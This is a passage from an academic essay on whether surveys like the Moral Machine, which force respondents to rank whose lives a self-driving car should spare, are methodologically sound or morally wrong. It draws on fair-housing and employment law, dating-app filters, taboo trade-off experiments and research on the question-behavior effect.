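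The figure would be the same if 12 people sincerely wanted cars to kill men first and the other 88 decided based on whether the car would swerve. Forced answers can't distinguish this case from the earlier one. Adding an equality option would, because 98 people would choose it in the earlier case and 88 in this one. Nobody knows the real proportions. These numbers show only that a preference of 0.12 could appear even if almost nobody wanted cars to act on it.

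Bigman and Gray make the same point with a thought experiment about race. If the Moral Machine had forced its visitors to choose between black and white people, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but they would not have shown that people want cars that discriminate by race. A visitor anxious not to seem racist might also save the black person every time, which would reveal just as little about the cars he wants. Bigman and Gray warn readers not to mistake a forced choice for a policy that people support, but they don't say that it would be wrong to ask.

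But how someone breaks ties can itself matter. A doctor who sincerely says she treats all patients equally, but picks the white patient whenever two cases look the same, is discriminating. A forced choice might reveal this, whereas a questionnaire with an equality option would probably miss it.

### The word "kill"

In a published reply, Awad and colleagues accept that visitors could not explicitly express a preference for equality in the dilemmas, but they object to the wording of Bigman and Gray's third answer, which was to treat children and the elderly equally. The other two answers mentioned killing and this one did not, so people who chose it may have felt that they were sparing everyone. Awad and colleagues suggest that it would be just as accurate to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

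Bigman and Gray had foreseen part of this problem. In a second study, they gave 843 Americans a reworded third answer, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But Awad and colleagues point out that the share choosing the equality answer fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The participants came from a different panel and a single country, so the new wording may not explain the whole fall.

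Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, worded the third answer even more bluntly. They asked 102 people about three pairs: a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. For each pair, the third answer stated a rule and the deaths it would cause, such as cars alternating between killing the doctor and killing the homeless person. The table shows how many people chose the third answer under each of the three wordings.

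| Wording of the third answer | Men and women | Young and old |
|---|---|---|
| Treat their lives equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide whom to kill without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a named rule, with the deaths spelled out | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The last sample was small and the studies differed in other ways, so the contrast between the columns is more informative than the exact figures. Support for ignoring gender hardly depends on the wording, while support for ignoring age nearly halves. With the deaths spelled out, 58.8% of participants would save the child. That preference therefore exists outside the Moral Machine, which probably exaggerated it. Status falls between gender and age, with 73.5% choosing the third answer for the doctor and the homeless person.

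After thirteen dilemmas, visitors to the Moral Machine could open a page with nine sliders, one for each dimension. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the midpoint meant that age should not count. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, most still strongly favored the young. For gender and fitness, the most common position was equality, consistent with the weak preferences in the dilemmas. The results of the two methods clearly differed only for status. Users had spared high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues think that the dilemmas may have picked up an implicit bias, and that users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it.

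Each slider, though, started roughly where the user's earlier choices had put it, so a user who left it alone was confirming the site's estimate. At least one of the nine sliders was touched by only about a third of these users. For each slider, Awad and colleagues checked the users who had moved it and found much the same pattern, but a starting point can influence people even when they move away from it. In their earlier chapter on the experiment, Paulo and colleagues add that users may not have wanted to contradict the choices they had just made. Many did contradict them on status, so the starting point can't have determined every answer. The age result is therefore decent evidence, though it would have been stronger if the sliders had started in the middle.

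### What "equally" means

An equality option has its own defect, because it doesn't specify what to do. If a car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man, Paulo and colleagues point out that ignoring gender rules out one reason for choosing but leaves the choice unmade. Picking at random gives each person the same chance of being spared. Always staying on course is also impartial about gender, but it gives the woman no chance. Across the three pairs, 76.1% of participants accepted staying on course, compared with 67.0% for a random choice and 61.1% for alternating.

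Some of these rules have odd results. In another example, a car will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves left, which kills only the child, or right, which kills only the mother. A rule against choosing between them would keep the car on course and kill both. A sensible impartial rule would have to put saving one of them first, and then be impartial about which.

A vague equality option can create an apparent preference, just as a forced choice can. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 39.7% of the people offered a third answer said that cars should treat a larger and a smaller group equally. Some of them may have wanted the car to toss a coin between one person and five, but most probably meant that every life counts the same, which is usually considered a reason to save the five. After the rewording, the figure fell to 17.9%. An answer like "treat them equally" also attracts people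 who want to look fair and people who have only their dislike of the alternatives in common.

Some respondents may have no settled view for either format to measure. In *What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) asked the public how serious it would be for a self-driving car to mistake one kind of object for another, such as a person for a piece of road. One participant commented that they got a sense of what to rate higher or lower only while taking the survey. This is just one comment, but people who have never thought about whom a car should kill plausibly form their opinions while answering. The options they see would then help to shape their opinions as well as how they report them.

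Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, three of the Moral Machine's creators, later wrote in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that public opinion may sometimes settle a reasonable disagreement among experts, but only if it holds up across different experimental designs and is free of prejudice. The preference for saving more lives comes close to meeting this standard, since 81.6% still supported it in Bigman and Gray's reworded study. The preference for the young holds up in some designs but not others, and the preference for executives over homeless people meets neither condition.

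### From a bad measure to a wrong

The Moral Machine gave respondents no way to reject the comparison between lives. This is the same kind of research mistake a soup company makes if it asks customers whether they prefer tomato or mushroom and leaves out "neither". The company may end up making too much mushroom soup, but it hasn't wronged anyone. A critic who thinks the Moral Machine's omission was also a moral fault therefore has to add a premise. The most plausible one is that researchers wrong a group of people if they present its members' lives as less worth saving when they could easily have let respondents reject the comparison.

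This premise doesn't rule out every forced choice. A researcher looking for hidden bias may need to leave out the equality option, and then the comparison isn't needless. The premise also doesn't apply to a question with a clear equality option. A critic who still objects to such a question must think it wrong to raise the trait at all.

One could also argue that the format wrongs respondents by misrepresenting them. A visitor who believes that all lives are equal may be counted as preferring the executive. This complaint is fair but not grave. According to Awad and colleagues, participants knew the study's purpose and could withhold their data.

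The philosopher John Harris went further and called the experiment "amoral and indeed immoral". As Paulo and colleagues summarize his argument, he thought it gave a false picture of public morality by treating thoughtless preferences as moral judgments. They reply that asking for preferences isn't immoral merely because some of them conflict with the law. Harris would also need to show that giving a false picture of public morality is immoral and not just mistaken.

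Still, a flaw in method can weaken the justification for asking an unpleasant question. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, agree that experts, not a referendum, should make the rules, but argue that experts need to know what the public wants even when they intend to refuse it. This is a good reason to ask about children, because many people do want cars to spare them and would expect an explanation if the rules did not, but a poor reason to make people choose between an executive and a homeless man, because most of the public already agrees that the two should be treated equally. An official who relied on the forced answers would prepare to defend equal treatment to a public that mostly supports it.

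## Questions that law and platforms forbid

In the United States, a landlord can break the law by asking a caller's race, even if she doesn't answer and never wanted the apartment. Critics of surveys that rank lives could cite rules like this as evidence that lawmakers already accept their main idea, that asking can be wrong whatever anyone does with the answer. But lawmakers have restricted questions for several reasons, some of which don't apply to surveys.

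### Landlords

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 originally covered race, color, religion and national origin. Congress added sex in 1974 and disability and familial status (mainly, having children at home) in 1988 (Carpenter, 2024, *The Fair Housing Act (FHA)*). Most of the Act restricts actions by landlords and sellers, such as refusing to rent to someone, but one provision, 42 U.S.C. 3604(c), forbids anyone to make or publish a statement about the sale or rental of a home that "indicates any preference, limitation, or discrimination" based on one of these traits.

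The Fair Housing Act's ban on discriminatory advertising also applies to newspapers. In 1972 an appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Sobeloff, applied it to the publisher of a Maryland weekly that had advertised an apartment in a "white home". Few advertisements are so blunt, and in harder cases judges ask whether the words would suggest a preference to an ordinary reader, who is "neither the most suspicious nor the most insensitive of our citizenry". A speaker can break the law without meaning to express a preference, although evidence that he meant to will count against him. This is close to Anderson and Pildes's view that the meaning of an act is public and that the person who acts can be wrong about it.

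A question can also indicate a preference. In 1990 Stanley Jancik advertised a one-bedroom apartment near Chicago with the words "mature person preferred". A fair-housing group suspected that he was turning families away, and had two volunteers call him under invented identities. Rovner (1995) describes the calls in *Jancik v. Department of Housing and Urban Development*. Jancik asked one volunteer, Cindy Gunderson, what kind of name she had. She said it was Norwegian, and he asked whether that meant "white Norwegian or black Norwegian", then asked again when she didn't reply. He asked the other volunteer, Marsha Allen, about her job, income, age, marital status, race, children and pets. Allen, who was black, did not tell him her race and asked why he wanted to know, and he said he had to screen applicants.

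An administrative judge ordered Jancik to pay Allen $2,000, the fair-housing group about $21,000 and the government a $10,000 penalty, and the appeals court upheld the decision. Neither volunteer was looking for a home, and Allen never answered the question about race, so the ruling comes close to punishing a question for its own sake. But Rovner did not decide whether asking about race is enough by itself to break the law. She relied on the context. Jancik had told both callers that he didn't want children or teenagers in the building, he had pressed Gunderson about what sort of Norwegian she was, and he had never rented to a black tenant.

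Meskill (1992) considered a milder question in *Soules v. United States Department of Housing and Urban Development*, where a realtor in Buffalo had asked a caller, "How old is your child?" Meskill held that asking about children does not in itself break the law, because a landlord can have good reasons to ask, such as local limits on how many people may live in an apartment. He agreed with the government that there is no legitimate reason to consider an applicant's race. Likewise, there can be legitimate reasons to ask driverless-car questions about age, but not about race. California's housing law leaves less to interpretation because it prohibits "any written or oral inquiry" about a home seeker's protected traits.

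The federal rule on statements also covers some people whom the rest of the Act exempts. A landlady who lives in a building with no more than four apartments may refuse to rent to a family because it has children, but she may not tell the family so. Schwemm, in *Discriminatory housing statements and s. 3604(c)*, points out that it looks strange to hold her liable for giving her real reason but not for saying nothing or inventing an excuse. He argues that Congress did this deliberately and wanted the rule to achieve something that a ban on refusals could not.

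The rule against discriminatory housing statements helps protect people from being insulted while they look for a home. *Rodriguez v. Village Green Realty, Inc* (Second Circuit, 2015) concerns a real estate agent who texted the mother of a girl with autism and epilepsy that the new owner would not go on renting to the family because the girl should live nearer to medical treatment. The agent later admitted that she had never discussed the girl's health with the new owner. The judges said that the rule guards against "psychic injury", and that a statement can break it without being aimed at any identifiable person. They said the rule also aims to stop such statements from narrowing the range of homes that people feel able to look for.

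### Roommates.com

The website Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. It had about 150,000 active listings, and users had to answer its questions to register. People with a room had to say whether straight men, gay men, straight women or lesbians lived there, and whether children did. People looking for a room had to give their sex and say whether they would bring children. Everyone then filled in a page of preferences, where the options for male housemates were "Straight or gay", only straight, only gay, or no males. The company did not ask about race. It published the answers in each user's profile and used them to decide which listings other users would see.

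Two fair-housing groups sued, and the company relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which a website does not count as the publisher of information that others provide. The trial judge accepted this defense and dismissed the federal claim without deciding whether the site had broken housing law.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reheard the case en banc, with eleven judges instead of the usual three. Kozinski (2008), in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, wrote for the majority that section 230 did not protect the questions, because the company had written them itself. The three dissenters accepted that but disagreed about the profiles and the search system. A website loses its immunity for information that it helps to "develop", and the majority thought that a company helps to develop an answer when it requires one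 and supplies the options. In the opinion's best-known sentence, Kozinski wrote, "Unlawful questions solicit (a.k.a. 'develop') unlawful answers." The company kept its immunity for a text box in which users could describe themselves and the housemate they wanted. Some had written that they were "NOT looking for black muslims", but the company had only asked them for a paragraph or two.

The court ruled only that section 230 did not protect the company. It left the trial judge to decide whether the site's questions broke housing law and whether the Constitution protected them, although the sentence about unlawful questions, taken out of context, sounds like a ruling on the first point. Kozinski said that asking a question can certainly violate the Fair Housing Act, and added in a footnote that the judges in Jancik's case had "expressly held" it unlawful to ask applicants about race and family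 status. The footnote overstates that decision, in which Rovner declined to say whether asking about race was enough to violate the Act.

The majority also made two guesses about how the site influenced its users. The fair-housing groups had argued that people who had just answered questions about sex and sexual orientation would be encouraged to write something discriminatory in the text box. The majority thought this encouragement "extremely weak, if it exists at all". But in another footnote it wrote that by making users express a preference, the company "makes discrimination both possible and respectable". Critics of the Moral Machine could quote the second remark and defenders the first, but the majority cited no evidence about users for either.

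Users may not have had to express a preference. In *Fair Housing Council, et al v. Roommates.com, LLC*, an earlier opinion for three judges, Kozinski (2007) noted that they could leave the preference menus blank. The 2008 majority opinion doesn't mention this. Margaret McKeown did in her dissent, and said that a user who selected nothing would see everyone. Leaving the menus blank therefore worked much like choosing an equality option.

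The trial judge then ruled that the company had broken the law by prompting users for discriminatory preferences, matching them on that basis and publishing the results. He ordered it to stop and to pay the groups almost $500,000 in legal fees. Three appeals judges overturned his decision in 2012. Kozinski (2012), in *Fair Housing Council, et al v. Roommates.com, LLC*, accepted that the site would clearly violate the Fair Housing Act if the Act applied to housemates, but concluded that it didn't. He took the Act's word "dwelling" to mean a whole house or apartment, not a share of one. Otherwise, he reasoned, a woman could not insist on living with other women, and an observant Jew could not look for someone who would keep the kitchen kosher. Applying the Act to such choices would also raise serious constitutional doubts, because people have a right to choose whom they live with. Since users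 could lawfully choose housemates by sex, sexual orientation or whether they had children, the company could lawfully help them do it. Elizabeth Brancart, the groups' lawyer, told the Los Angeles Times that she was worried about boarding houses, where tenants also share living rooms and bathrooms (*Roommate-finder doesn't facilitate discrimination, court rules*).

So the questions were lawful because acting on the answers was lawful. This makes Roommates.com weaker evidence that asking is wrong in itself. A gay man who reads profiles that say "only straight males" may feel just as insulted whether or not housing law applies to housemates, but the 2012 opinion does not discuss this insult. The small landlady is better evidence for the critics, because the law forbids her to announce a preference that it lets her act on.

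### Employers

Kozinski also mentioned that an employer may not ask an applicant's religion. American law is more explicit about disability. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, before offering a job, an employer may not ask whether an applicant is disabled, but it may ask whether the applicant can do particular tasks, such as lifting boxes. After making an offer, it may ask medical questions if it asks them of everyone starting the same kind of job. Britain's Equality Act also restricts questions about health before a job offer, with an exception for monitoring the diversity of applicants. Under the British Act, asking a question is not in itself disability discrimination, but rejecting someone because of the answer may be.

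These rules keep information from employers when they could most easily misuse it. An applicant might also find the question insulting, but preventing insults was probably not lawmakers' main aim, since they let an employer ask much the same thing a week later. The British exception is even stronger evidence of this, because it lets an employer ask about disability to find out whether disabled people are getting a fair chance.

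The European Court of Justice (2008) ruled that an employer directly discriminates if it publicly states that it will not hire people of a certain ethnic origin, even without an identifiable complainant. The court reasoned that such statements are likely to put people off applying and so make it harder for them to find work. The case concerned Feryn, a Belgian firm that fitted doors. One of its directors reportedly told newspapers that he would not hire people of Moroccan origin because customers didn't trust them. Brightmine's *Centrum voor Gelijkheid van Kansen en voor Racismebestrijding v Firma Feryn NV* adds that he later denied saying so. Belgium's anti-discrimination agency took the firm to court, although it could not name anyone whom the firm had turned away.

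The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, had given another argument for the same result. If such statements were allowed, he said in a passage quoted in theHRDIRECTOR's *Public statements of a discriminatory policy amount to direct discrimination*, racist employers could avoid hiring minorities by advertising their racism in advance, because minorities would not apply and so could not be rejected. He also thought the statements humiliated and demoralized people who would have liked the job, according to Personnel Today (2008). His point about humiliation would apply to some insulting surveys, but the court's point about deterring job seekers would not, because surveys offer no jobs. The judges also let an employer rebut the accusation by showing that it did not discriminate when hiring, which suggests that they cared more about who gets jobs than about what the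 director's words expressed.

### Dating apps

No such law applies to dating. Kozinski noted in 2008 that it is "perfectly legal" to choose a partner by sex, race or religion, so a dating site may ask about all three and let users search by them. Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men, chose to remove its ethnicity filter in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

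The case for removing an ethnicity filter from a dating app is that it lets a user exclude a whole ethnic group without looking at any of its members, and presents this as an ordinary preference, like wanting someone tall. Some dating companies kept their filters, arguing that members of minorities use them to find one another. This objection is serious, because a black woman who wants to meet black men in a mostly white town loses more from the change than a white man who never thought about race. Users can also still reject people by race when they look at the photographs, so removing the filter may have little effect on who gets messages. It would still spare people the knowledge that the company has provided a button for hiding them.

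### Why forbid a question?

Lawmakers and companies have had at least three reasons for these rules. They want to prevent discrimination, to spare people insult, and to keep prejudice from looking normal by denying it a public outlet. Preventing discrimination is the most familiar aim, but it gives critics of surveys the least support. If it were the only aim, a question would be harmless whenever the answer could not reach anyone in a position to discriminate. Only the other two aims support the claim that asking does harm whatever happens to the answers.

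The best way to tell which reason lies behind a rule is to see whether the rule still applies when the discrimination itself is legal. In the dispute over Roommates.com, the objection to the questions failed once the judges decided that people could choose housemates as they liked, so it must have depended on preventing discrimination. The rule against the landlady's announcement still applies even though she is allowed to turn the family away, so it needs another justification. One possibility is that the rule spares the family an insult. Another is that a family that reads "no children" in several advertisements may give up on the neighborhood, including the buildings that would have taken it. That would be a material harm, but it can only occur when there are homes to look for.

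Even if the landlady's main offense is insult, she insults someone by announcing a decision. Jancik's question did much the same, because an ordinary listener would have inferred that he preferred white tenants. Someone who asks the public which of two strangers to save hasn't announced a preference and may not have one. The critics' best parallel is therefore a question that reveals the asker's own attitude, which many survey questions don't do.

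### Brokers and researchers

A real estate broker who asks a caller's race is asking about the caller herself, has something she needs, and can refuse her on the spot. Visitors to the Moral Machine needed nothing from it and were asked about people in drawings. Most rules on questions are justified by the need to prevent discrimination, which hardly applied here unless carmakers meant to use the results. The insult was also less direct. Allen heard the question from a man who could turn her away, whereas a homeless man may never hear of the Moral Machine. If he does, he learns that strangers were asked on a website whether to kill someone like him, which is unpleasant but doesn't threaten his chances of finding a room.

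The aim of denying prejudice a public outlet applies better to ranking lives. If the judges were right in footnote 26 of the Roommates.com opinion that requiring people to state a preference makes it respectable, the Moral Machine could have had the same effect, and it had millions of visitors. But the judges were guessing, and their guess is a poor basis for condemning a whole method of research.

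The preferences page on Roommates.com resembles a survey more closely than Jancik's phone calls do, because it asked users which kinds of people they would accept and gave them a fixed set of answers. Suppose a psychologist copied that page, removed the listings, and asked a thousand anonymous volunteers whether they would live with a gay man. Section 3604(c) would not apply, since nobody would be selling or renting a home. The answers could show how much trouble gay men have finding a room, and a gay volunteer would have much less reason to take the question as a rejection. Removing the listings would remove most of what was objectionable about the page, even though the wording stayed the same.

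The traits that discrimination law protects also differ from those that the Moral Machine compares. The Fair Housing Act covers sex and disability but not age or social status. Jancik asked Allen about her job and income as well as her race, and the judges found no fault with those questions, which a landlord may need to ask to check whether a tenant can pay. Yet the Moral Machine's creators would find the comparison between an executive and a homeless man the hardest to justify, so discrimination law gives critics the least help with their strongest example.

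Extending these bans to surveys would also raise a free speech objection. In her dissent, McKeown warned that the Roommates.com decision would discourage speech online, because millions of websites ask questions with menus of answers, including customer surveys about age, sex and household income. The majority replied that a company risks liability only if it contributes to something illegal. That reply protects surveys, since the state can hardly accuse a pollster of helping someone to discriminate if nobody is choosing a tenant or an employee.

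American courts have upheld restrictions on discriminatory advertisements partly because the advertisements propose illegal transactions. In 1973 the Supreme Court allowed Pittsburgh to stop a newspaper from printing job advertisements in separate columns for men and women, because hiring by sex was itself illegal. The rule against the small landlady is harder to defend this way, because the Act lets her discriminate when she chooses tenants but forbids her to announce it. Schwemm still thinks that, with minor exceptions, judges could enforce section 3604(c) much more vigorously without violating the First Amendment. An anonymous survey about driverless cars proposes no transaction, and it collects people's views on public policy, the kind of speech the First Amendment protects most strongly.

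However, having a right to ask a question doesn't make it a good one. A university can refuse to approve a survey that the state could not ban. Researchers can also drop a comparison from their own list, as Grindr dropped a filter that no law had forbidden.

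## What answering does to the person asked

A visitor to the Moral Machine might feel morally worse for having taken part, or might think or act differently afterwards. Psychologists have looked for both effects, though mostly by asking people other questions, such as whether to allow the sale of adoption rights or whether they intend to floss.

### Trades that people refuse to consider

The best-known evidence of taint comes from five experiments in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000). The experiments build on the idea of a sacred value, which a community treats as too important to weigh against ordinary goods. Most people will pay a gardener but think it wrong to put a price on a friend or a vote. A taboo trade-off is a comparison that people think it wrong even to consider, such as a child's life against money. On this theory, someone who considers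 such a trade for a long time damages his standing as a decent person even if he refuses it.

Tetlock and colleagues predicted that people would react to taboo trades with outrage at anyone who considers them and with moral cleansing, meaning acts that reaffirm the threatened value. They also predicted a "mere contemplation effect", in which people feel the need to cleanse themselves after only thinking about a taboo trade. If that is right, a question could taint even a respondent who gives the decent answer.

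For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 127 students from political groups and identified 90 of them as clear libertarians, conservatives, liberals or Marxists. The students judged routine purchases, such as food and legal advice, and nine trades that most Americans find objectionable, including the sale of votes, body parts and adoption rights for orphans. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how willing they were to volunteer against a fictitious ballot proposal to legalize the sale of adoption rights. Half the students answered this question before they saw the list of trades, and half afterwards.

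Liberals and conservatives were more willing to volunteer if they had already judged the trades than if they had not (5.68 against 4.35 for liberals, 5.46 against 4.48 for conservatives). Judging the trades first made no difference to the libertarians, who thought baby auctions a good idea and scored about 2, or to the Marxists, who disliked even many routine purchases and scored above 5 either way.

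Tetlock and colleagues offer two explanations. The students may have felt dirty after thinking about baby auctions, or the list may have convinced them that such proposals had real support and needed opposing. The second explanation, which involves no taint, could also apply to surveys. A respondent who has to choose between an executive and a homeless man may conclude that someone is seriously thinking of programming cars this way, and decide to object.

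### One life against another

In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a new liver. In the taboo version, the operation would cost a million dollars that the hospital could spend on equipment and doctors' salaries. In the other version, the hospital had only one liver, and Robert had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old boy. Tetlock and colleagues call this a tragic trade-off, because it sets one sacred value against another. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others read that he found it very difficult and took a long time. The table shows their average outrage at him on a seven-point scale.

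| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A child's life or money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child's life or another's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants thought worse of Robert if he hesitated between Johnny and the money, but better of him if he hesitated between Johnny and another child. Outrage was 1.51 when he quickly chose Johnny over the money and about 3.4 when he made the same choice after long thought. Participants who read about the million dollars were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign than those who read about the two boys (4.88 versus 4.06).

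This experiment is hard to reconcile with the claim that comparing lives is corrupting in itself. Participants thought less of Robert if he weighed one boy against another quickly, but not for making the comparison. By that standard, a respondent who agonizes over which of two patients should get a kidney is behaving well.

But the two boys were almost the same age and equally sick, so Robert had no trait to rank them by. If the second patient were sixty, the choice would still be between two lives. The case would be less clear if one patient were an executive and the other homeless. Someone who saves the executive because of his position is weighing the homeless man's life partly against money and success, which makes the choice more like the one between a life and a million dollars.

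Tetlock and colleagues explain taboos with the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people object when someone applies market reasoning to a relationship that runs on other rules. One example they give is the rule of one person, one vote. If people hold a similar rule about rescue, ranking by status breaks it but tossing a coin does not. The taboo would then come from the use of the trait, not from comparing lives. This extension of the theory is plausible, but the experiment did not test it because the researchers did not vary the two boys' traits.

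### When race enters the calculation

Two further experiments do show that adding a trait can make an acceptable calculation unacceptable. Both concern the use of group statistics, called base rates, to judge a group's members. In the first, students read about an insurance executive setting prices in six towns. Each year, 10% of houses in three of the towns had a fire or break-in, compared with under 1% in the other three. Some students also read that 85% of the people in the riskier towns were black, and others that 85% were white.

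Students with liberal views on race were most in favor of charging every town the same price when the risky towns were mostly black, and significantly less in favor when those towns were mostly white. They objected that using the risk figures would be wrong even if the figures were true, and they were no more likely than other students to dispute them.

In the second of these experiments, 330 participants played insurance agents and set the price of a homeowner's insurance in a high-risk part of Columbus, Ohio. Some then learned that 70% of the people in that zone were black, compared with 10% in the safest one, and could change the price. Twenty-seven of the 52 liberals lowered it, as did nine of the 40 moderates and two of the 48 conservatives. Liberals who had learned about the racial mix also expressed more interest in attending black cultural events and a rally for racial equality. They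 were also more willing to help find a missing student, a cause unrelated to race, though this effect was weaker.

This effect was larger than in the experiments on baby auctions and Johnny's liver, perhaps because the participants had acted themselves rather than read about a proposal or somebody else's decision. They were in a similar position to a visitor who clicks through thirteen dilemmas and then learns from the results page that he sacrificed the homeless man most often. If the analogy holds, a visitor who believes in equality might leave the site more determined to treat homeless people fairly.

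But eleven participants raised the price when they learned that the zone was mostly black. Nine of them were conservatives, about a fifth of the conservatives who received the information. A survey could similarly make most respondents a little fairer and a few less fair.

### Does reaffirmation rule out normalization?

Liberals and conservatives in Tetlock and colleagues' first experiment opposed baby auctions more after thinking about them. They should have opposed them less if thinking about a repugnant trade made it seem normal. In the final experiment, some Christian fundamentalists considered whether chance events could have changed the life of Jesus, such as Joseph refusing to believe that Mary's child was divine. They were especially likely to say that they would do more for religious causes in the coming year. Tetlock and colleagues count four experiments out of five in which people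 reaffirmed their values after considering a threat to them.

The researchers changed the order of their questions and found that participants who had already expressed outrage, or already corrected their insurance price, were just as keen on cleansing as those who had not. This is indirect evidence that reaffirming a value, for example by condemning baby auctions, does not leave people feeling free to do nothing else.

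These results are evidence against the idea that a single exposure weakens people's values, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Tetlock and colleagues measured only what people said they would do, in the same session and with nothing at stake. The comparison between liberals and conservatives who judged the trades first and those who judged them second involved only about sixteen students in each group. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of any of the five experiments. Hanselmann and Tanner's *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* describes two later experiments with taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs, but these measured how difficult and upsetting people found the choices, not whether people reaffirmed their values afterwards. Difficulty and distress did not always go together, which fits the idea that a sacred value can make a choice easier because people who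 hold one refuse to bargain over it.

Tetlock and colleagues also think that taboos can fade. What people find unthinkable changes over time. Wealthy Americans could pay other men to do their military service during the Civil War, but this had become unacceptable by the First World War. Tetlock's earlier work showed that people object less to buying and selling organs when they are convinced that the trade would save lives and that the poor would get help to buy organs and would not have to sell their own out of desperation. It took reasons to weaken the taboo in that case, and although a bare question includes none, the Moral Machine does offer one. It tells visitors that the brakes have failed and that somebody will die whatever they choose, which is the sort of consideration that makes a forbidden comparison look like a sad necessity. It is unknown whether it had this effect on anyone.

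### The question-behavior effect

A second body of research asks whether questions change what people do. If a researcher asks students whether they will vote, more of them vote, and if she asks whether they will cheat on a test, fewer of them cheat. Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect*, group the proposed explanations into four families:

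- **Attitudes.** The question brings an existing attitude to mind, where it can guide the next decision. In one experiment, asking people about candy bars made them choose the ones they already liked more often, and the ones they disliked less often.
- **Consistency.** The question reminds people of the gap between how they ought to behave and how they have behaved, and they act better to relieve the discomfort.
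- **Fluency.** Answering is a kind of rehearsal, so the same response comes more easily later.
- **Motivation.** Answering creates an intention or a plan, which people then carry out.

If the attitude explanation is right, a visitor's mild contempt for homeless people would come to mind more easily after thirteen dilemmas. If the consistency explanation is right, the same visitor might instead remember that he believes in equality and feel ashamed. Spangenberg and colleagues tested both explanations by checking which kinds of question and behavior produced larger effects. Seven of the twelve predictions from consistency held up, compared with two of the eight from attitudes, but the researchers call this only a rough guide. In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Wood, Conner and Miles (2016) found little support for either explanation.

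The size of the effect is also in dispute. The table compares these two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, with a third on health behavior, *The question-behavior effect* (Rodrigues, O'Brien and French, 2015). It gives each result in standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another. The last column shows how many of 100 people who were asked would do more of the behavior than the average person who was not asked. If asking had no effect, the number would be 50.

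| Meta-analysis | Experiments pooled | Effect | People out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodrigues and colleagues | 33 on health behavior | 0.09 | 54 |
| Wood and colleagues | 116 on intention and prediction questions | 0.24 | 59 |
| Spangenberg and colleagues | 104 on many behaviors | 0.28 (from a correlation of 0.137) | 61 |

Rodrigues and colleagues doubt even the smallest of these figures. They found signs of publication bias, meaning that experiments with little or no effect were less likely to be published. Only one of the trials they reviewed had registered its plan in advance, and it found no effect. Some researchers may also have measured the effect of something besides the questions. A Canadian team found that blood donors gave more often after filling in a questionnaire, but it had also sent them reminders and thank-you notes. Two later trials without reminders found no effect.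 After 41 studies, Rodrigues and colleagues still thought it unclear whether the question-behavior effect exists.

Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) updated that review after several large preregistered studies had appeared, and gave it a firmer title, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*. So the effect is probably real, at least for health, but small.

The experiments that Spangenberg and colleagues pooled apply better to a doctor who answers a survey about which of two patients should have a ventilator than to a visitor to the Moral Machine. Most of the experiments asked people what they themselves would do, and the doctor may face that choice. The Moral Machine asked what a car should do, and few visitors would ever program one. Its format might still make the effect larger than usual, since questions with two possible answers changed behavior more than questions with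 a sliding scale, and questions on a computer changed it more than questions by telephone or mail.

Even then, the direction of the change is hard to predict. Spangenberg and colleagues say that, for most behaviors, questions push people toward what they think they ought to do. A doctor who believes in treating patients equally should therefore become slightly fairer. But in some experiments, asking students about skipping class or using illegal drugs made them do these things more, apparently because the questions brought out an attraction that the students would not have admitted. Asking a doctor to rank patients might likewise bring out a hidden preference for those of high status.

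### Choosing between immigrants

The closest thing to a direct test comes from political science. Researchers who study prejudice often want to measure it in the same survey as an experiment, and they worry that whichever comes first will distort the other. *Where to place sensitive questions* (d'Urso, Bonilla and Bogdanowicz, 2025) reports four studies of this problem, which placed the prejudice questions before the experiment, after it or in a separate survey at least a week earlier.

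One of the studies closely resembles the Moral Machine. The researchers showed 590 white Americans five pairs of immigrants, who varied in religion, country of origin, sex, education and command of English, and required them to choose exactly one from each pair to get a green card. Some participants answered questions measuring resentment of Muslim Americans before making the five choices, and others answered them afterward. If choosing between people by religion made respondents more or less prejudiced, the two groups should have scored differently.

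Respondents who had just made the choices did not differ significantly from those who were about to make them (p = 0.084) or from those who had answered a week earlier (p = 0.28). A gap as large as the first would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The other studies used messages about Black Lives Matter, news stories about health care and welfare, and a choice between candidates for judge. In each, people scored much the same on measures of racism or sexism whether they answered before or after the experiment.

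d'Urso and colleagues also checked whether answering questions about prejudice affects the choices that follow. Respondents who had just answered the questions about Muslims chose Middle Eastern immigrants 46.4% of the time, significantly less than half. Those who answered a week earlier chose them 47.5% of the time, and those who answered afterwards 48.4%, and neither figure differed significantly from half. It would be easy to read this as evidence that the questions stirred up prejudice, but the three figures did not differ significantly from one another. Respondents with low resentment also seemed to turn against Muslim immigrants only when the questions came first. That result disappeared after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

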